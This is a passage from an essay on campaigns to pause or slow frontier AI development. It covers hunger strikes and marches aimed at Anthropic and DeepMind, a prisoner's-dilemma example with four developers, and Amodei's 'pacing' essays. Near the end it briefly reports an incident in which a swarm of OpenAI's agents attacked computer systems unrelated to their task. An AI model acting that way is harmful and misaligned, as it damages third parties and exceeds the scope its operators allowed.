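The demand should mostly have gone to governments, because only they can make every AI developer stop, and a company that stops alone leaves its rivals free to carry on. But Reichstadter had already asked Anthropic to push for an international agreement. By late 2026 Amodei was asking the US government to slow down the whole industry, though he still refused to have Anthropic stop.

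### Three ways to ask for a stop

Reichstadter's first demand was for a unilateral stop, whatever Anthropic's rivals did.

Trazzi's statement outside Google DeepMind began much like Reichstadter's. He then asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to halt too. Trazzi thought this pledge was reasonable, given what Hassabis had already said about safety, and expected a company like DeepMind to give in.

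Samin told Trazzi that the other companies were "vanishingly unlikely" to agree unless the US government told them to. He suggested that Trazzi instead ask DeepMind to ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China stopped its own developers.

That is close to Reichstadter's second demand, that Anthropic use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. Samin criticized Reichstadter's strike more harshly than Trazzi's, but Reichstadter's position on this point was closer to Samin's than Trazzi's was. Unlike Samin, Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop before any treaty existed.

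### An example with four developers

Suppose four equally advanced companies must each choose whether to keep racing or stop. Each gets 2 points if all four race and 3 if all four stop, since everyone is then safer. A company gets 0 if it alone stops and 4 if it alone keeps racing. These invented numbers make a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by refusing to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the label to the real companies.

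Now suppose D refuses to stop. If A stops unilaterally, its score falls from 2 to 0 while B, C and D continue. If A, B and C sign a conditional pledge instead, D's refusal means they never have to act on it, so all four keep racing and the signers keep their 2 points.

D can't get 4 points by refusing, because the others won't stop without it. As long as nobody can cheat in secret, D gets 3 points if it signs with the others and 2 if it doesn't. So if D refuses, it either doesn't trust the others to keep their word or thinks it would do better in a race than in a joint stop. Inspectors could deal with the mistrust. If D prefers to race, somebody needs the power to overrule it.

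The word "all" also gives every company a veto. If each company independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is about 41 percent with four companies and about 11 percent with ten.

Samin therefore thought the commitment was worthless without government action, though he granted that having DeepMind's position on record would help. The pledge's defenders liked that DeepMind would give up little by making it, and campaigners for a pause would get a publicity win if DeepMind said yes. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he wouldn't have joined a march against AI in general, but that the "elegance" of this demand impressed him.

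The pledge would not stop any company by itself, but it could make a law easier to pass, because a company that has publicly agreed to stop if all the others do will find it awkward to lobby against a law requiring that.

Hassabis did shift his position a little in January 2026, when he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would be open to a conditional pause, according to Stop The AI Race (2026), a protest group that Trazzi helps to organize and that is separate from Stop AI. That is some evidence for making a smaller demand, although being open to a pause does not commit him to one.

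### Chief executives or governments?

The case for addressing a chief executive is practical. Amodei has more say than anyone else over what Anthropic trains next, he has admitted the danger, and people can protest outside his office. Companies can also act faster than legislatures.

In September 2026, state lawmakers asked the frontier AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Their appeal, posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), did not treat the agreement as a replacement for laws. But if legislators turn to the companies because legislatures are too slow, it is hard to call Reichstadter naive for doing the same a year earlier.

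The first reason to address governments is that only a government can compel company D to stop. The willing companies may also need government permission to pause together. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer pause some of its work whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause too while the failure is investigated. It calls the scheme promising but warns that it could violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

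In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. Amodei would need a public mandate to set the pace for everyone else, though not to stop his own company.

Other campaigners were already addressing governments. Pause AI wants an international AI safety agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and wants governments to allow the training of powerful general AI systems only if developers can guarantee their safety. Its members have protested at international AI summits as well as outside companies. Before the Seoul summit in May 2024, its founder, Joep Meindertsma, said the people attending were "the only ones who have the power to stop this race."

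On September 22, 2025, three weeks into Reichstadter's fast, Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced a much broader appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, during the high-level week of the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviors of AI to prohibit everywhere. They suggested examples but left the choice to governments. Within days, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralized international control of AI.

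Asking governments worked no better that month than asking Amodei, since the laureates were refused and Reichstadter got no reply. Congress had still done little a year later. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described lawmakers struggling to find consensus while President Trump remained opposed to regulation. Governments can bind every developer, but someone has to persuade them to, and the head of a leading AI company is unusually well placed to try.

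### From pausing to pacing

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. The commitment had fallen well short of Reichstadter's first demand, because it required a stop only after Anthropic had found a danger. But it didn't depend on what rivals did, and dropping it took the company further from what he had asked for.

On March 21, Stop The AI Race marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's xAI. The organizers wanted each chief executive to say publicly whether he would pause if every other major AI company in the world paused. They thought Amodei might be persuadable, because he had said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race.

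Futurism reported that Reichstadter was one of nearly 200 protesters, but wrongly described their demand as a complete stop to AI development. In their invitation, the organizers asked for a conditional pause on frontier development, and Campbell (2026) reported the same in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. The march therefore demanded less than Reichstadter's hunger strike had. This doesn't mean he had changed his mind, since he could want Anthropic to stop alone and also want everyone to stop together.

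Anthropic made the case for collective action in a 2026 report. According to Fudan University's summary, the company said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a verified pause by laboratories in several countries. The laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Anthropic is in the position of company A in the four-company example, explaining why it won't pause first.

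In June Amodei turned to lawmakers. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* opens with the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* trying to rouse Treebeard, a wise tree who takes a full day to say hello. Amodei compared AI to the fast-moving hobbits and political institutions to Treebeard. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

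The employees followed on July 28 with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Its 1,224 initial signers, including Amodei, worked at frontier AI companies. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

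By that evening 546 people at Anthropic had signed, almost a tenth of its staff and a much larger share than at OpenAI or Google. Reichstadter had once hoped to find ten people of integrity in the building. Hundreds of Anthropic's employees were now saying publicly that the world might need a way to slow their work, though it takes less courage to sign a letter that your chief executive has signed than to refuse to do your job.

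Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the bridge would be closed at once. Mowshowitz replied that the mild wording let so many people sign. It also made the letter easy for a politician to support. A week later Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, backed the letter and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026).

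Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, while adding that this did not mean halting training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
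3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The protesters also turned to government. Trazzi noted that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both called for government intervention and that the federal government had not yet responded. His group therefore planned a march to City Hall to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. A local order could at best have stopped work in San Francisco, not at Google DeepMind's London office or at any developer in China.

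### How far did Amodei move?

On November 30 Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he outlined a federal law to slow AI development and said what Anthropic would do in the meantime. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which rules out the unilateral stop Reichstadter demanded. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he left that judgment to Anthropic and gave no test for it.

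Amodei accepted two small delays that didn't depend on his rivals. Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research on making AI more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

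Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect using a model from his group, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The model suggested that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thought that figure was slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout AI's takeoff, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These forecasts are uncertain, but they suggest that the delays would make little difference.

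*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) was much less polite. Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the sequel, he changed the 50 to 85, while his own advice was to stop the car.

Amodei did not make the conditional pledge in either essay. The word "undesirable" suggests that his objection goes beyond the fear of losing to a rival. One of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, would no longer apply if they stopped too. But he also expects great benefits from AI and thinks careful companies can build it safely, and those reasons would still apply if everyone stopped. In the four-company example, he may prefer a slower race to a joint stop. If so, the pledge would carry a risk for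 him, because the others might agree to stop and he would then have to stop too.

Amodei came closest to Samin's suggestion when he asked a government to restrain every frontier company in its jurisdiction. The law he proposed would require risk assessments and outside testing, and it would let the government block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. These rules would slow the companies down, but Samin wanted the government to stop them all.

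Lifland supported much of this but thought it fell short. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would let development resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. That is closer to what Reichstadter wanted, although Reichstadter did not make the stop depend on the outcome of negotiations.

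Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with several of the proposals but objected that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the law's initial reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

No source links Amodei's change of position to the hunger strike. In September he gave two reasons for it: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Both developments came long after Reichstadter had gone home. Amodei can say that he changed course when the evidence changed. Reichstadter could answer that this is what he had warned about,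 since the companies slowed down only after AI agents had attacked someone, and they were lucky that the damage was small.

Reichstadter is not known to have responded publicly to either essay. Futurism quoted him in its report on the March protest, but at least some of the quotes came from his interview with Wilkins on the ninth day of his fast. He demanded an immediate stop then, so a 14-day wait would probably not satisfy him.
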